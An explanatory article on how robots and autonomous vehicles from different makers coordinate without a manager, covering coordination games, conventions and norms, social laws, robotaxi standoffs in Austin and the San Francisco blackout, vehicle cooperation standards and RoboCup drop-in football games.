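# How robots without a manager coordinate in unforeseen situations and form new norms

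## Why robots that meet without a plan can fail to coordinate

Robots that share a space usually have a *manager*, a person or program that assigns roles, tasks or priority while the robots are running. Examples include the dispatch program in a warehouse and the traffic light at a street crossing. A *designer* is whoever builds, trains or updates the robots and decides what they should value. Designers differ from managers mostly in timing, because they act before the robots run or between runs.

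Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies many programs or machines acting side by side, have asked for decades how robots could coordinate without a manager. The question is becoming practical. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, expect cars from several manufacturers to share the roads, and robot assistants to share hospitals, warehouses and homes, with a different party designing and deploying each.

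Two delivery robots, one carrying meals and the other linen, approach each other in a hospital corridor where parked beds leave room for only one to pass. Different companies built them, and they share no dispatcher or radio protocol. They will collide if both drive on, and neither will make its delivery if both keep waiting. The task is easy and either robot could go first, yet they may still fail at it, as robotaxis have when they blocked one another in the street. This is *unstructured coordination*, in which agents must fit their actions together although nobody fixed the roles, protocol, partners or situation in advance. Below, saying that a robot "knows" or "expects" something means only that its program holds a piece of information or a prediction and acts on it.

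### Four things the robots may not know

The meal robot may not know the linen robot's *policy*, the mapping from what that robot perceives to what it does. The linen robot might always yield, always push on, or wait three seconds and then push on. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) raises this problem for self-driving cars, which have to predict other drivers from their goals, beliefs and capabilities and may need to coordinate closely with another brand's driving software.

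A robot may also not know which situation it is in. The linen robot has stopped, perhaps to give way, but it could also be unloading, waiting for a lift, or broken. Whether the other robot should drive on depends on why the linen robot stopped.

Robots can also fail to coordinate when they share a rule but disagree about the cue it depends on. Suppose both robots follow the rule that whoever reaches the narrow stretch first goes first. Each times the arrivals with its own sensors and clock, so if they arrive within a fraction of a second of each other, both may record themselves as first.

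Even with all of that settled, meals first and linen first would work equally well, and nothing in the situation favors either. Better cameras would help the robots see the cue but wouldn't help them make this choice.

### The passing game

For example, if both robots go, each might get −10. If both wait, each gets 0. If one goes first, it gets 2 and the other gets 1, because the second robot also reaches its ward, but a little later.

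| | Linen robot goes | Linen robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Meal robot goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Meal robot waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

(The meal robot's payoff comes first in each cell.) This is a *coordination game*, meaning that several combinations of actions work and each robot's best action depends on the other's. It has two obvious *equilibria*, combinations in which neither robot gains by changing only its own action. In each, one robot goes and the other waits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) describes a similar game called Telephone Tag, in which a call drops and each party would rather the other paid to call back, but would pay rather than not talk. Both games are "impure" coordination problems, because the players want to coordinate but disagree a little about how.

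Now suppose the two robots are exact equals, with the same program and nothing to tell one from the other. Any reasoning that ends in "go" for one ends in "go" for the other, so neither tidy solution is open to them. What they can do is randomise. Let each go with probability *p*. Against such a partner, a robot that goes gets −10 with probability *p* and 2 with probability 1 − *p*, which comes to 2 − 12*p*. A robot that waits gets 1 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, which comes to *p*. In equilibrium the two amounts must be equal, because if one were larger the robot would always take that action and stop randomising:

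2 − 12*p* = *p*, so *p* = 2/13, or about 15%.

Both robots then wait in about 72% of meetings (11/13 squared), exactly one goes in 26%, and both go in 2%. Each robot's expected payoff is 2/13, about 0.15, whereas even the robot that goes second gets 1 when they coordinate. Raising the penalty for a collision doesn't help. With −100 in place of −10, *p* falls to 2/103 and both robots wait in 96% of meetings.

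If the robots follow a rule that the one on the right goes first, exactly one goes in every meeting. A robot that is on the right half the time then averages 1.5, nearly ten times what it got by randomising. Their positions act as a coin toss that both can see. The game theorist Robert Aumann named this kind of arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*: the agents tie their choices to a shared signal, and none gains by being the only one to ignore it. Shared signals help in other coordination problems too. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry, two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants average 2/3 each if they randomise separately, and 3/2 each if they toss one coin between them.

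But the rule can easily fail. Suppose only the meal robot has it, while the linen robot still goes at random with probability 2/13. The meal robot then goes in half of all meetings, and the two collide in 1/13 of them (almost 8%), more than three times as often as when neither had a rule.

Suppose instead that both robots know the rule, but neither can tell that the other does. Philosophers call this *mutual knowledge*, which by itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, implies nothing about what anyone thinks the others know. Going beats waiting only when the chance that the other robot also goes is below 2/13, so the robot on the right needs to be about 85% sure that its partner will give way. Otherwise it should wait. The robot on the left waits too, so they are stuck even though both know the rule.

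A rule that the robot on the right goes can also fail if each robot judges "right" from its own position. When two robots meet head-on, slightly offset so that each is nearer the wall on its own right, both judge that they are on the right and go. If they are offset the other way, both judge that they are on the left and wait. If the two offsets are equally common, the average is −5, far worse than having no rule. A shared floor plan with one side marked as right would fix this, provided both robots carry the same plan.

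### Where a convention comes from

"The robot on the right goes first" is a *convention* in roughly the sense the philosopher David Lewis defined in his 1969 book *Convention*. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation, and it must meet five conditions: (1) everyone conforms to it; (2) everyone expects everyone else to conform; (3) everyone has about the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions; (4) everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided at least all but one do; and (5) there is another, incompatible regularity that everyone would prefer everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it. All this must also be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

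The corridor rule fits this description. The choice of rule is arbitrary, since letting the robot on the left go first would have worked just as well. Once the rule is in force, it sustains itself, because a robot on the left that pushes in gets −10 instead of 1. The robots don't need to have agreed to the rule. David Hume made this point more than two centuries earlier with the example of two men in a rowing boat who come to row in time without speaking.

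Lewis's definition is probably too strict for machines. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, and imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Similarly, a robot with "right goes first" written into its code has no representation of the other rule, but its own rule is still arbitrary. For robots, a convention can be defined more loosely as a shared solution to a recurring coordination game that each agent follows because it expects the others to, although another solution would have worked.

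Reasoning about the game doesn't seem to be enough for strangers to settle on the same solution initially. In John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general theory of how rational players should select an equilibrium, players randomise between two perfectly symmetrical options, which leaves the robots no better off. Lewis's explanation of how strangers coordinate came from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had argued in 1960 that people converge on whichever option stands out, a *focal point*. Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station.

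Schelling explained that answer decades later in *Thomas Schelling*, an interview with Steelman (2005). Many of the people he had asked were students, at a time when most men and women in New England attended separate colleges. Couples met in New York, where their trains arrived at Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer. The idea for the question came from a road trip on which Schelling and two friends lost each other in San Antonio. Afterward, they spent an afternoon each silently working out where they would meet if it happened again. Before leaving home, each had given his mother a list of cities where he would look for mail, and all three chose the main post office.

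What stands out depends on what people already share. Two robots that one company trained on the same data may well single out the same feature of a corridor, but robots from rival companies have no particular reason to. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert went further, arguing that merely noticing that an option stands out gives nobody a reason to take it, since the others may not. Fellow philosopher Brian Skyrms asked how it could ever become common knowledge that they will.

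Experience helps robots coordinate, but Robert Sugden has pointed out that they can learn different rules from the same experience. Suppose that in ten meetings in a row, the robot on the right went first and was also the one heading for the lifts. In the eleventh meeting, the robot heading for the lifts is on the left. It has learned that the robot heading for the lifts goes first, while its partner has learned that the robot on the right goes first. Both rules fit the first ten meetings, but now each robot expects to go first, and they collide. Sugden concludes that learners need shared standards for which patterns to carry forward, and arriving at those standards is another coordination problem.

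### Conventions and norms

A *norm* is a shared rule about what agents ought to do. Agents often uphold norms with *sanctions*, which are costs or signals of disapproval that one agent directs at another for breaking the rule. Some norms are also conventions, but the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's framework distinguishes conventions from social norms by whether people are tempted to defect, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' piece on *Norms in the Wild*. Once a group has settled on a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, nobody is tempted to defect, so people only need to expect that others will conform. A social norm has to overcome a temptation, so people also need to believe that others think they ought to conform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) calls these two beliefs empirical and normative expectations.

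Robots sharing a corridor may need both a convention and a norm. Letting the robot on the right go first is a convention. "Don't unload in the narrow stretch" is a norm, because a robot that unloads there saves itself half a minute but delays everyone else. It saves that time whether or not the others follow the norm, so expecting them to follow it gives the robot no reason to do the same. Preventing this requires either a penalty for unloading there or a robot designed not to do it.

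Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks an established convention acts against their own preferences and everyone else's, and people who see this will reproach or distrust them. Gilbert replied that conventions need not become norms, since rational agents could follow one without ever regarding it as a rule or enforcing it. Robots may well be such agents, as two of them could follow a right-first convention for years without any notion that they ought to.

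In any single meeting of the passing game, a robot on the left loses by pushing in, but a company might still gain by building a fleet that always goes, whichever side it is on. At first its robots would average −4, because they get 2 on the right and −10 on the left. If other makers' robots learn to give way, however, the fleet gets 2 every time. If every company tries this, every meeting ends in a collision. The convention holds up much better against a stray robot than against a company that designs its fleet to ignore it, so a sanction would be useful against the company.

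### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is a manager. A corridor controller that directed one robot to go and the other to wait would remove all doubt about policies, cues and choices, at least for robots connected to it and built to obey. The alternative is to supply a rule beforehand. In the classic study of that idea, *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a Stanford project to put about a hundred mobile robots in a planned building, each programmed by a different member of the department. They thought that a single programmer could not plausibly control them all, and that nobody would want to reprogram every robot whenever one joined or left. They saw similar problems with settling everything on the spot, since a central controller might get more requests than it could handle, and robots without one might have to negotiate at every step.

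Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed *social laws*: restrictions that every programmer obeys and can assume the others obey, such as keeping to the right of the path. Designers make these laws, and no manager is needed while the robots run. To show what such laws can achieve, they used an idealised grid of cells on which the robots move in step. Their first traffic law is for robots that can't sense one another. Every robot keeps moving along the same fixed loop, which passes through every cell. The robots never collide, but one may have to travel around the whole grid to reach a neighbouring cell.

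Shoham and Tennenholtz found that simple traffic rules soon produce deadlocks among robots that can sense their immediate neighbours. If every robot gives way to whoever comes from the right, for example, four robots that reach a crossing together will all wait, because each has another on its right. Their more elaborate law lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid. The first robot to reach a junction has priority, and ties go to robots travelling along columns. The law also limits how often a robot may turn and prescribes a waiting routine inside each block. Within these limits, each robot plans its own route. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the law prevents collisions. They also proved that, if there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a journey about as long as the grid is wide takes at most around three times as long as it would on an empty floor.

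As the corridor shows, these strong guarantees depend on two assumptions. Every robot obeys the law, and all robots are equally able to tell who arrived first, because the model runs on one clock and makes no allowance for faulty sensors. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge the first assumption and ask how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. They also concede that designing a law in advance is sometimes infeasible, because the makeup of the agents is unknown or changes over time.

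They end their paper by asking whether agents could converge on a law through trial and error. The remaining remedy is a convention that the agents form themselves, as simulated drivers have done by learning. It needs neither a controller nor an agreement among companies. In a position paper, Li and colleagues argue for something similar. They propose "dynamic" norms that evolve through interaction and feedback instead of fixed ones, because they consider coordination mechanisms worked out in advance impractical when different parties build and deploy the agents. But their equation for how such norms stabilise assumes an equilibrium towards which the agents drift, and so leaves out the hard part, which is how two strangers come to have one.

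A convention that robots form for themselves also has drawbacks. Each error they make during trial and error scores −10, and they may settle on an outcome that no designer would have chosen. For example, "the linen robot always waits" is an equilibrium of the passing game, as stable as any other, but it gives one robot a payoff of 2 and the other a payoff of 1 indefinitely. The robots coordinate successfully, but whether the outcome is acceptable depends on what the designers and the people waiting for linen care about.

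### Choosing a rule and inventing one

Designers can't foresee every situation and write a rule for each, so robots must do some of the coordinating themselves. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a corridor, such as whether a door is open, a bed is in the way or the other robot is loaded, already give over a million combinations. That count leaves out who owns the other robot and which software update it received last night. Designers also can't always work out how robots will behave together by studying each one separately. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its components, because it arises from their interaction.

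The work would be hard even with a complete list. Shoham and Tennenholtz called a law useful if, under it, every agent can always plan a way from any important state to any other, whatever the rest do. Finding such a law from a full description of the agents is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the number of states grows. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identified restricted cases that can be solved efficiently.

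A designer can write good rules that cover many situations without listing them. As Shoham and Tennenholtz remark, one can see the value of keeping right without simulating anybody's route. But every rule relies on terms like "path", "right" or "arrived first", and eventually two robots will meet where those terms don't apply, such as in a lobby with no path or at a door that one of them has been holding open for a nurse.

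The robots may then need either of two quite different things. In the passing game, the options are known. Each robot can go or wait, the candidate rules are right-first and left-first, and the only difficulty is choosing the same rule. The learning models that the encyclopedia's *Convention* reviews all address this kind of problem. They start from a given set of strategies and are used to find which one a population ends up with. Social laws also work within a given set of actions. Formally, each law lists conditions under which an existing action is forbidden, so it can remove actions but never add one.

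If the beds block the corridor completely, going and waiting are both useless, and no way of choosing between them will help. A good solution might be for the robots to swap loads across the gap and turn round, so that the linen robot delivers the meals on its own side and the meal robot delivers the linen. Neither designer listed that action, so one robot would have to come up with it and the other would have to recognise the offer. If the beds stayed there all week, both would also need to remember to swap at this spot. Between choosing a known action and inventing one, robots could also form a new rule from familiar parts, such as "the heavier load goes first". A population of robots could be very good at settling on one of two known rules and still be unable to do any of this.

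## Robotaxis that block one another, 2025 and 2026

Robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, and they now meet on public streets much as the two delivery robots met in their corridor. Several companies run them in Austin, Texas. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, uses Jaguar cars with its own sensors and software. Amazon's Zoox has a box-shaped vehicle, and Tesla has the two-seat Cybercab. A visitor in November 2026 also saw cars from a fourth company, Avride, according to T3's *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered*. Each company's dispatch program sends its own cars to passengers but has no authority over a rival's cars.

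### Three makers on one narrow street

A bystander in Austin filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab stuck on a street with parked cars along both sides. It happened on 25 October 2026, during a Formula 1 weekend that had brought extra robotaxis onto the roads, according to *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street*, a web page from the radio station 610 KONA.

World Journal's *誰會讓路？*, a Chinese-language news report, gives the most detailed description. The Waymo and the Cybercab were heading the same way. A parked car was holding up the Cybercab, and the Waymo was in the middle of the street when the Zoox came towards it. The Zoox backed up a little at a time until it reached a parked car and could go no further. The Waymo kept moving closer, although by then there was enough room to drive past.

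610 KONA also reports that the Waymo went round a stopped Cybercab and then met the Zoox. But *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), an article that a user uploaded to the Chinese portal 凤凰网, reports that the Cybercab reversed, moving back and forth several times to make way while the Waymo crept forward. It attributes this account to the person filming. Both cars may have reversed at different moments, or one of the writers may have mixed them up.

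Nobody has published how the standoff ended. World Journal points out that the video stops too early to show it, and none of the three accounts quotes Waymo, Zoox or Tesla. It's also unknown whether remote staff stepped in, or how the Waymo's software interpreted the Zoox's movements. One online commenter, going only by the video, guessed that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back and was following it like a car driving ahead, which would explain the creeping.

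If World Journal has the sequence right, the standoff involved more than choosing who goes first. The Zoox had given way, but the Waymo still had to steer into the space beside it. A rule that only told each car to go or wait wouldn't have covered that maneuver.

A second Austin standoff followed in early November. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relays the account of Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab. Dowling wrote that a Waymo "turned right at the light directly into the wrong lane" and stopped nose to nose with his car while another Waymo came up behind. His photographs show the Cybercab boxed in. An adequate rule already covered which lane to use, but by Dowling's account the first Waymo broke it. The Cybercab couldn't back up to resolve the standoff because the second Waymo was behind it.

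Many such meetings presumably end well and go unfilmed, but Tesla has released some in footage promoting its safety report. Infobae's *En video* (2026) describes a Tesla robotaxi stopping completely while a Waymo turned too wide and entered part of its lane, and another braking at night for an Avride car that merged too close. Tesla chose these clips, and neither Waymo nor Avride answered Business Insider's questions about them. The clips show that one cautious car can be enough to avoid a collision. But if Tesla's cars always stop for cars that enter their lane, a rival company has less reason to prevent its own cars from doing so.

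### Standoffs inside one fleet

Waymos have also blocked other Waymos, so rival software may not explain the Austin standoffs. Miami New Times describes a 21-second video of two Waymos stopped at an intersection near Fifth Street and Alton Road in Miami Beach, both apparently trying to turn, while traffic built up behind one of them. Bystanders cheered when one finally turned right. The date of the video is unclear, and Waymo didn't immediately reply to the newspaper.

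InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* describes a worse case on a steep, narrow residential street in San Francisco. Two Waymos had touched, a third arrived from the opposite direction, and all three stopped.

A shared designer can avoid some of the difficulties that strangers have by giving both cars the same rule and making each car predict that the other will follow it. But identical programs can make identical choices, as in the passing game. If each car waits for the other to move, and starts when nothing has moved for three seconds, both will start together, detect each other and stop together.

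Designers can prevent this with a random delay. Computers on early shared network cables used the same method to avoid transmitting over one another. Suppose that each car picks a random moment within the next five seconds to start, and needs half a second to notice that the other has moved. The chance that they start within half a second of each other is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If they do, both stop and pick new delays, and the chance of failing twice in a row is under 4%. The cars don't need a manager, and it doesn't matter which goes first. The video from Miami Beach can't show whether one car got to go because of a random delay, a small difference in what the cars sensed or a message from remote staff.

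*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *miscoordination*, where agents fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal, from *conflict*, where their goals differ. The Miami Beach case looks like miscoordination, since one company wanted both trips completed. The Austin case also involves some conflict, because each company would rather have its own passenger go first. A random delay is a good remedy for miscoordination, but it works for conflict only if every company draws its delay honestly, since a company could gain by always choosing a short one.

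### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the power company PG&E cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of the city's traffic lights.

Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and then goes in turn. The rule needs no manager, and human drivers are supposed to follow it too. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's own account of the outage, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

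But the cars could also ask a remote worker before crossing. Waymo calls this a "confirmation check" and says it introduced the checks out of caution during its early deployment. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker, who doesn't drive the car, sends a signal about the safest action, and the car typically then proceeds.

This worked fairly well during the first hours. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the trouble grew as the outage lasted into the evening. Cars met more and more dark intersections and sent more requests, replies took longer, and some cars stayed where they were until an answer came. Waymo also describes a spike in requests and a backlog that added to the congestion.

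Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each in the affected area, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). In its summary of the hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stoppages with cars. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two stoppages per car.

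Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and a rough calculation suggests that headcount alone may not explain the backlog. If the cars had crossed 7,000 signals evenly over those eleven hours and asked for a two-minute check at each one, about 21 assistants working without a break could have answered them all. So either the requests came in a sharp peak, or each took much longer than two minutes, or far fewer than 70 people were available. Waymo would not give the hearing its ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

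The order in which staff answered the cars' requests may also have mattered. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, staff may have to free one particular car before any other can move, which is hard to do if the system treats each car's request as independent. If five cars stand in a line and only the front one has a clear road, answering the other four first frees none of them, but a first-come, first-served queue might do that. Smith also speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could create spiralling delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

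Some clusters were large. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation of public records, mentions six Waymos blocking an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocking a road at Alamo Square. The cars ran the same program and met the same kind of trouble on the same evening, so they needed help at the same time. Hammond and colleagues list "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the risks of networks of agents, which the blackout illustrates well.

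At least three Waymos hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained at the hearing that her responders had become "a default roadside assistance", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

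### Who managed the cars, and who repaired the rule

Police officers directed traffic at some intersections that night, which made them managers in the full sense. The remote assistants did only part of a manager's job. An assistant could tell a car that it was safe to cross, but the accounts of their work don't describe them setting the order in which cars crossed a junction. When the assistants fell behind in giving permission, cars that already had a workable rule stopped following it.

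Waymo's operations staff, who managed the fleet, eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. They had waited partly to let passengers finish their trips. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had asked the company's chief executive to take the cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the trouble an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that it did not look like a software failure in the cars.

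Koopman's description fits the backlog, but the cars' software also contributed to it. Designers had decided when a car should ask for confirmation and what it should do while waiting. Waymo notes that those decisions had worked in smaller outages, but they failed when hundreds of cars needed help at once.

The cars do not seem to have formed a new convention. Nothing in the accounts suggests that they developed a better way of sharing dark intersections as the evening went on, or that a car that had crossed ten became less likely to send a query about the eleventh. The fix came from their designer, Waymo, which announced fleet-wide updates within days. These kept the same rule but would give cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross "more decisively".

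The update should reduce the number of questions and is probably the right fix for this failure. It also removes some human checks, though these can be wrong. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and requested help from a remote operator. The operator gave it wrong information, and the car drove past the bus, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, a Czech article that cites the National Transportation Safety Board.

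### Cars with different conventions

Every driver was supposed to know the rule for San Francisco's dark traffic signals, but two fleets could also meet whose rules work well within each fleet and conflict with each other. Hammond and colleagues report a driving experiment in which agents with different driving conventions meet. They call the result a "zero-shot" coordination failure, meaning that the agents had not practiced together beforehand.

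It's easy to see how such a failure could arise. Suppose that company A's cars wait whenever the parked cars are on their own side of a narrow street. Company B's cars let whoever reaches the narrow part first go first. Within either fleet, the rule settles nearly every meeting. Now an A car meets a B car, with parked cars on one side only:

| | A car arrives first | B car arrives first |
|---|---|---|
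| **Parked cars on A's side** | Both wait | B goes |
| **Parked cars on B's side** | A goes | Both go |

If all four cases are equally common, half of the meetings fail even though each car follows its own rule. Company A could test its cars against one another for years without finding the problem. Hammond and colleagues make the same criticism of AI development in general, because developers build and test systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. On the Austin street, which had parked cars on both sides, company A's rule would have given no clear answer.

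In an experiment, researchers can pair agents deliberately and change only their conventions, which isn't possible with a bystander's video. Clashing conventions could explain the videos from Austin, but so could a perception error or a badly planned manoeuvre. Even a very high failure rate in an experiment wouldn't show how often real fleets clash, because that depends on what rules their designers chose and how often the fleets meet.

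### What the cars could tell one another

Cars that exchanged messages might avoid some of this. Standard J3216, from the engineering association SAE International, sorts cooperation between vehicles into four classes. In class A, *status-sharing*, a vehicle reports where it is and what it perceives. In class B, *intent-sharing*, it reports what it plans to do. In class C, *agreement-seeking*, vehicles propose actions to one another and settle on a joint plan. In class D, *prescriptive* cooperation, a vehicle carries out an instruction, for example from a road authority.

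On the Austin street, the Zoox could have sent the Waymo a status message giving the direction it was facing and reporting a parked car right behind it. If the commenter's guess was correct, that might have been enough. The Zoox could also have sent an intent message saying that it was about to stop reversing. But sharing intentions wouldn't settle which car goes first, since both cars can announce that they are going first. With agreement-seeking, the Waymo could have proposed that the Zoox stay put while it drove past on the open side, and the Zoox could have accepted.

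J3216 only classifies these exchanges. Companies would still have to agree on which car has priority and what a car should do when the other never replies or doesn't do what it agreed to do.

It is unclear whether any robotaxi companies have such an agreement. 凤凰网 says that cars from different makers can't communicate or negotiate priority, but gives no source. No account of the two Austin standoffs describes the cars exchanging messages. This is consistent with there being no protocol, but a bystander wouldn't see a radio message anyway.

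The publicly known arrangements are between companies and governments. California rules that took effect in July 2026 require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds, according to Centrum.cz. When officials close off an area, the cars must leave it within two minutes. This is a little like class D, except that the order goes through the company. SFCTA and neighbouring Contra Costa's transportation authority are also using a federal grant to develop emergency protocols, and city supervisors have asked Waymo to take part. Smith had argued for such joint planning to cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. None of these measures would settle which car should reverse when a Waymo and a Zoox block each other.

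### Fixed public rules and local habits

The blackout gives some support to fixed public rules. The rule for a four-way stop works the first time two strangers meet, and it covers human drivers as well as every make of robotaxi. Companies can test their cars against it before release. Outsiders can also recognise a violation, as Dowling did when the Waymo turned into the wrong lane, which makes sanctions possible. California police can now file a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, as Centrum.cz explains. The company must pass it to the state's motor vehicle department within 72 hours, or within 24 if somebody was at risk of injury. The department can respond by restricting the cars or suspending the company's permit, though the notice itself isn't a fine.

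Fixed rules can help even if they don't settle which car has priority. For four years, Smith has pushed for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the safe state that a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue its trip. He says a car that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as level 4, the grade of automation that needs no human to take over. A rule requiring waiting cars to clear the lane wherever possible would have helped in San Francisco even if the replies had been just as slow.

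One argument for local adaptation is that no public rule could cover every street, however many clauses it had. A rule that the car with room behind it reverses would have needed extra clauses in Austin, where the Zoox reversed until it ran out of room. Cars that often meet in the same places might find better solutions, such as always using a particular driveway as a passing place. They could also learn how another company's cars tend to behave, which no traffic code describes.

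Robotaxis would have to learn this in traffic, however, where a mistake can hold up an ambulance. Two fleets might learn different things from the same encounters, as the delivery robots did, and a software update could make what either fleet learned out of date. Companies also pool what their cars record and retrain the software centrally, so a habit learned in Austin might spread to a company's other cities, where it could be wrong. If designers decide which habits go into the next update, the cars haven't really formed a convention by themselves.

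A public rule is clearly better than local adaptation for encounters that are common and easy to describe, such as two cars meeting at a traffic light that is out. The case for local adaptation is stronger in situations the rule doesn't fit, but it remains unproven, since none of these incidents shows robotaxis developing a habit together. People, meanwhile, have adapted to the cars. According to GSMinfo, police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo to make it call for support.

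## Robot footballers placed in teams of strangers

From 2013 to 2015, the Standard Platform League of RoboCup, an annual international robotics competition, ran a drop-in player competition in which robots programmed by different groups played football on the same side without rehearsing. The league scored the results, whereas nobody counted how many of the robotaxis' chance meetings in Austin ended well. Genter, Laue and Stone (2016), who helped to organise the contests, describe them in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*. The 56 entries came from 30 organisations and played 38 games, and the three organisers knew of no larger experiment in which robots worked with unfamiliar partners.

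### Ad hoc teamwork

The idea for the games came from *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, in which Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged researchers to build an agent that can work efficiently and robustly with teammates it has never met, on tasks they can all contribute to. They called this *ad hoc teamwork*. Their example is a group of strangers who share no language and run to help an injured cyclist. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check his breathing, but they don't know which of them has a phone or first-aid training.

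All the helpers want the same thing, whereas the companies in Austin each wanted their own passenger to go first. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists three assumptions behind most work in the field: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the designer cannot control the teammates, and the teammates cooperate.

Stone and colleagues also proposed a test to compare two agents as ad hoc teammates. The evaluator replaces a random member of a team that is competent at some task, first with agent A and then with agent B, and repeats this with many teams and tasks. The better ad hoc teammate is the agent whose teams score more in total. Since A and B work with the same partners, a lasting difference between their scores must come from the agents. Stone and colleagues suggested pick-up games at RoboCup as a field test.

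### Rules, messages and scoring

Every team in the league had to use an unaltered NAO, SoftBank's humanoid robot, so the groups competed on software alone. Drop-in games were five against five, ideally with each robot from a different group. Between half an hour and several hours before a match, programmers learned who their robot's teammates would be, and the organisers told them not to make any arrangements.

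The robots had to decide their own roles. An ordinary league game has a designated goalkeeper, but in a drop-in game the first robot to enter its own penalty area got the goalkeeper's privileges, such as handling the ball. A side could have no goalkeeper, or two robots both acting as goalkeeper. In 2013 the referees kept sending the second robot off as an "illegal defender", but later rules let it stay.

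The robots had a common language, which makes the games easier than ad hoc teamwork in the strict sense. The league defined a wireless message with fixed fields for the robot's position, the ball's position and how long ago the robot last saw the ball. From 2014 a robot also had to report where it was heading and which role it intended to play, and in 2015 the league added suggestions for teammates' roles. The format was optional in 2013 and compulsory in 2014, though nobody checked that year. In 2015 robots that sent fewer than 20 messages a minute, or left required fields empty, could not play. These checks could not ensure that the messages were accurate, and robots that had lost track of their own position sent wrong ones.

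Scoring was difficult because a good robot can be placed in a weak team. Organisers of a similar contest in simulation found that goal differences stabilised only after about half of all possible team pairings had been played. The physical robots played at most eight games each, so human judges also marked their teamwork. In 2014, for example, judges gave 1 to 4 points for a sensible pass and deducted 2 for pushing a teammate.

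| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robots scored** | 6 | 23 | 27 |
| **Games** | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| **Basis of score** | Goal difference, judges | Goal difference, judges | Win, draw or loss; judges count double |
| **Winner** | B-Human | B-Human | HTWK |
| **Correlation with rank in main competition** | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

### Success with strangers and success at home

A correlation of 1 would mean that groups finished in the same order with strangers as with their own robots, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The correlations for 2014 and 2015 look low. The Australian team rUNSWift won the main competition in both years, but its robot came ninth both times when playing with strangers.

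These figures are weak evidence, though. In each of the later years, only about 20 groups were ranked in both competitions, and none of the three correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level. Luck with teammates also adds noise to the drop-in ranking. In 2014 the judges gave rUNSWift's robot the second-highest marks, yet its sides conceded slightly more goals than they scored. Genter and colleagues point to the Chilean team, which came fourth in the main competition that year but second from last in the drop-in competition, as a sign that a group's normal program may not be enough for playing with strangers. But that team also failed to field an active robot in some of its games.

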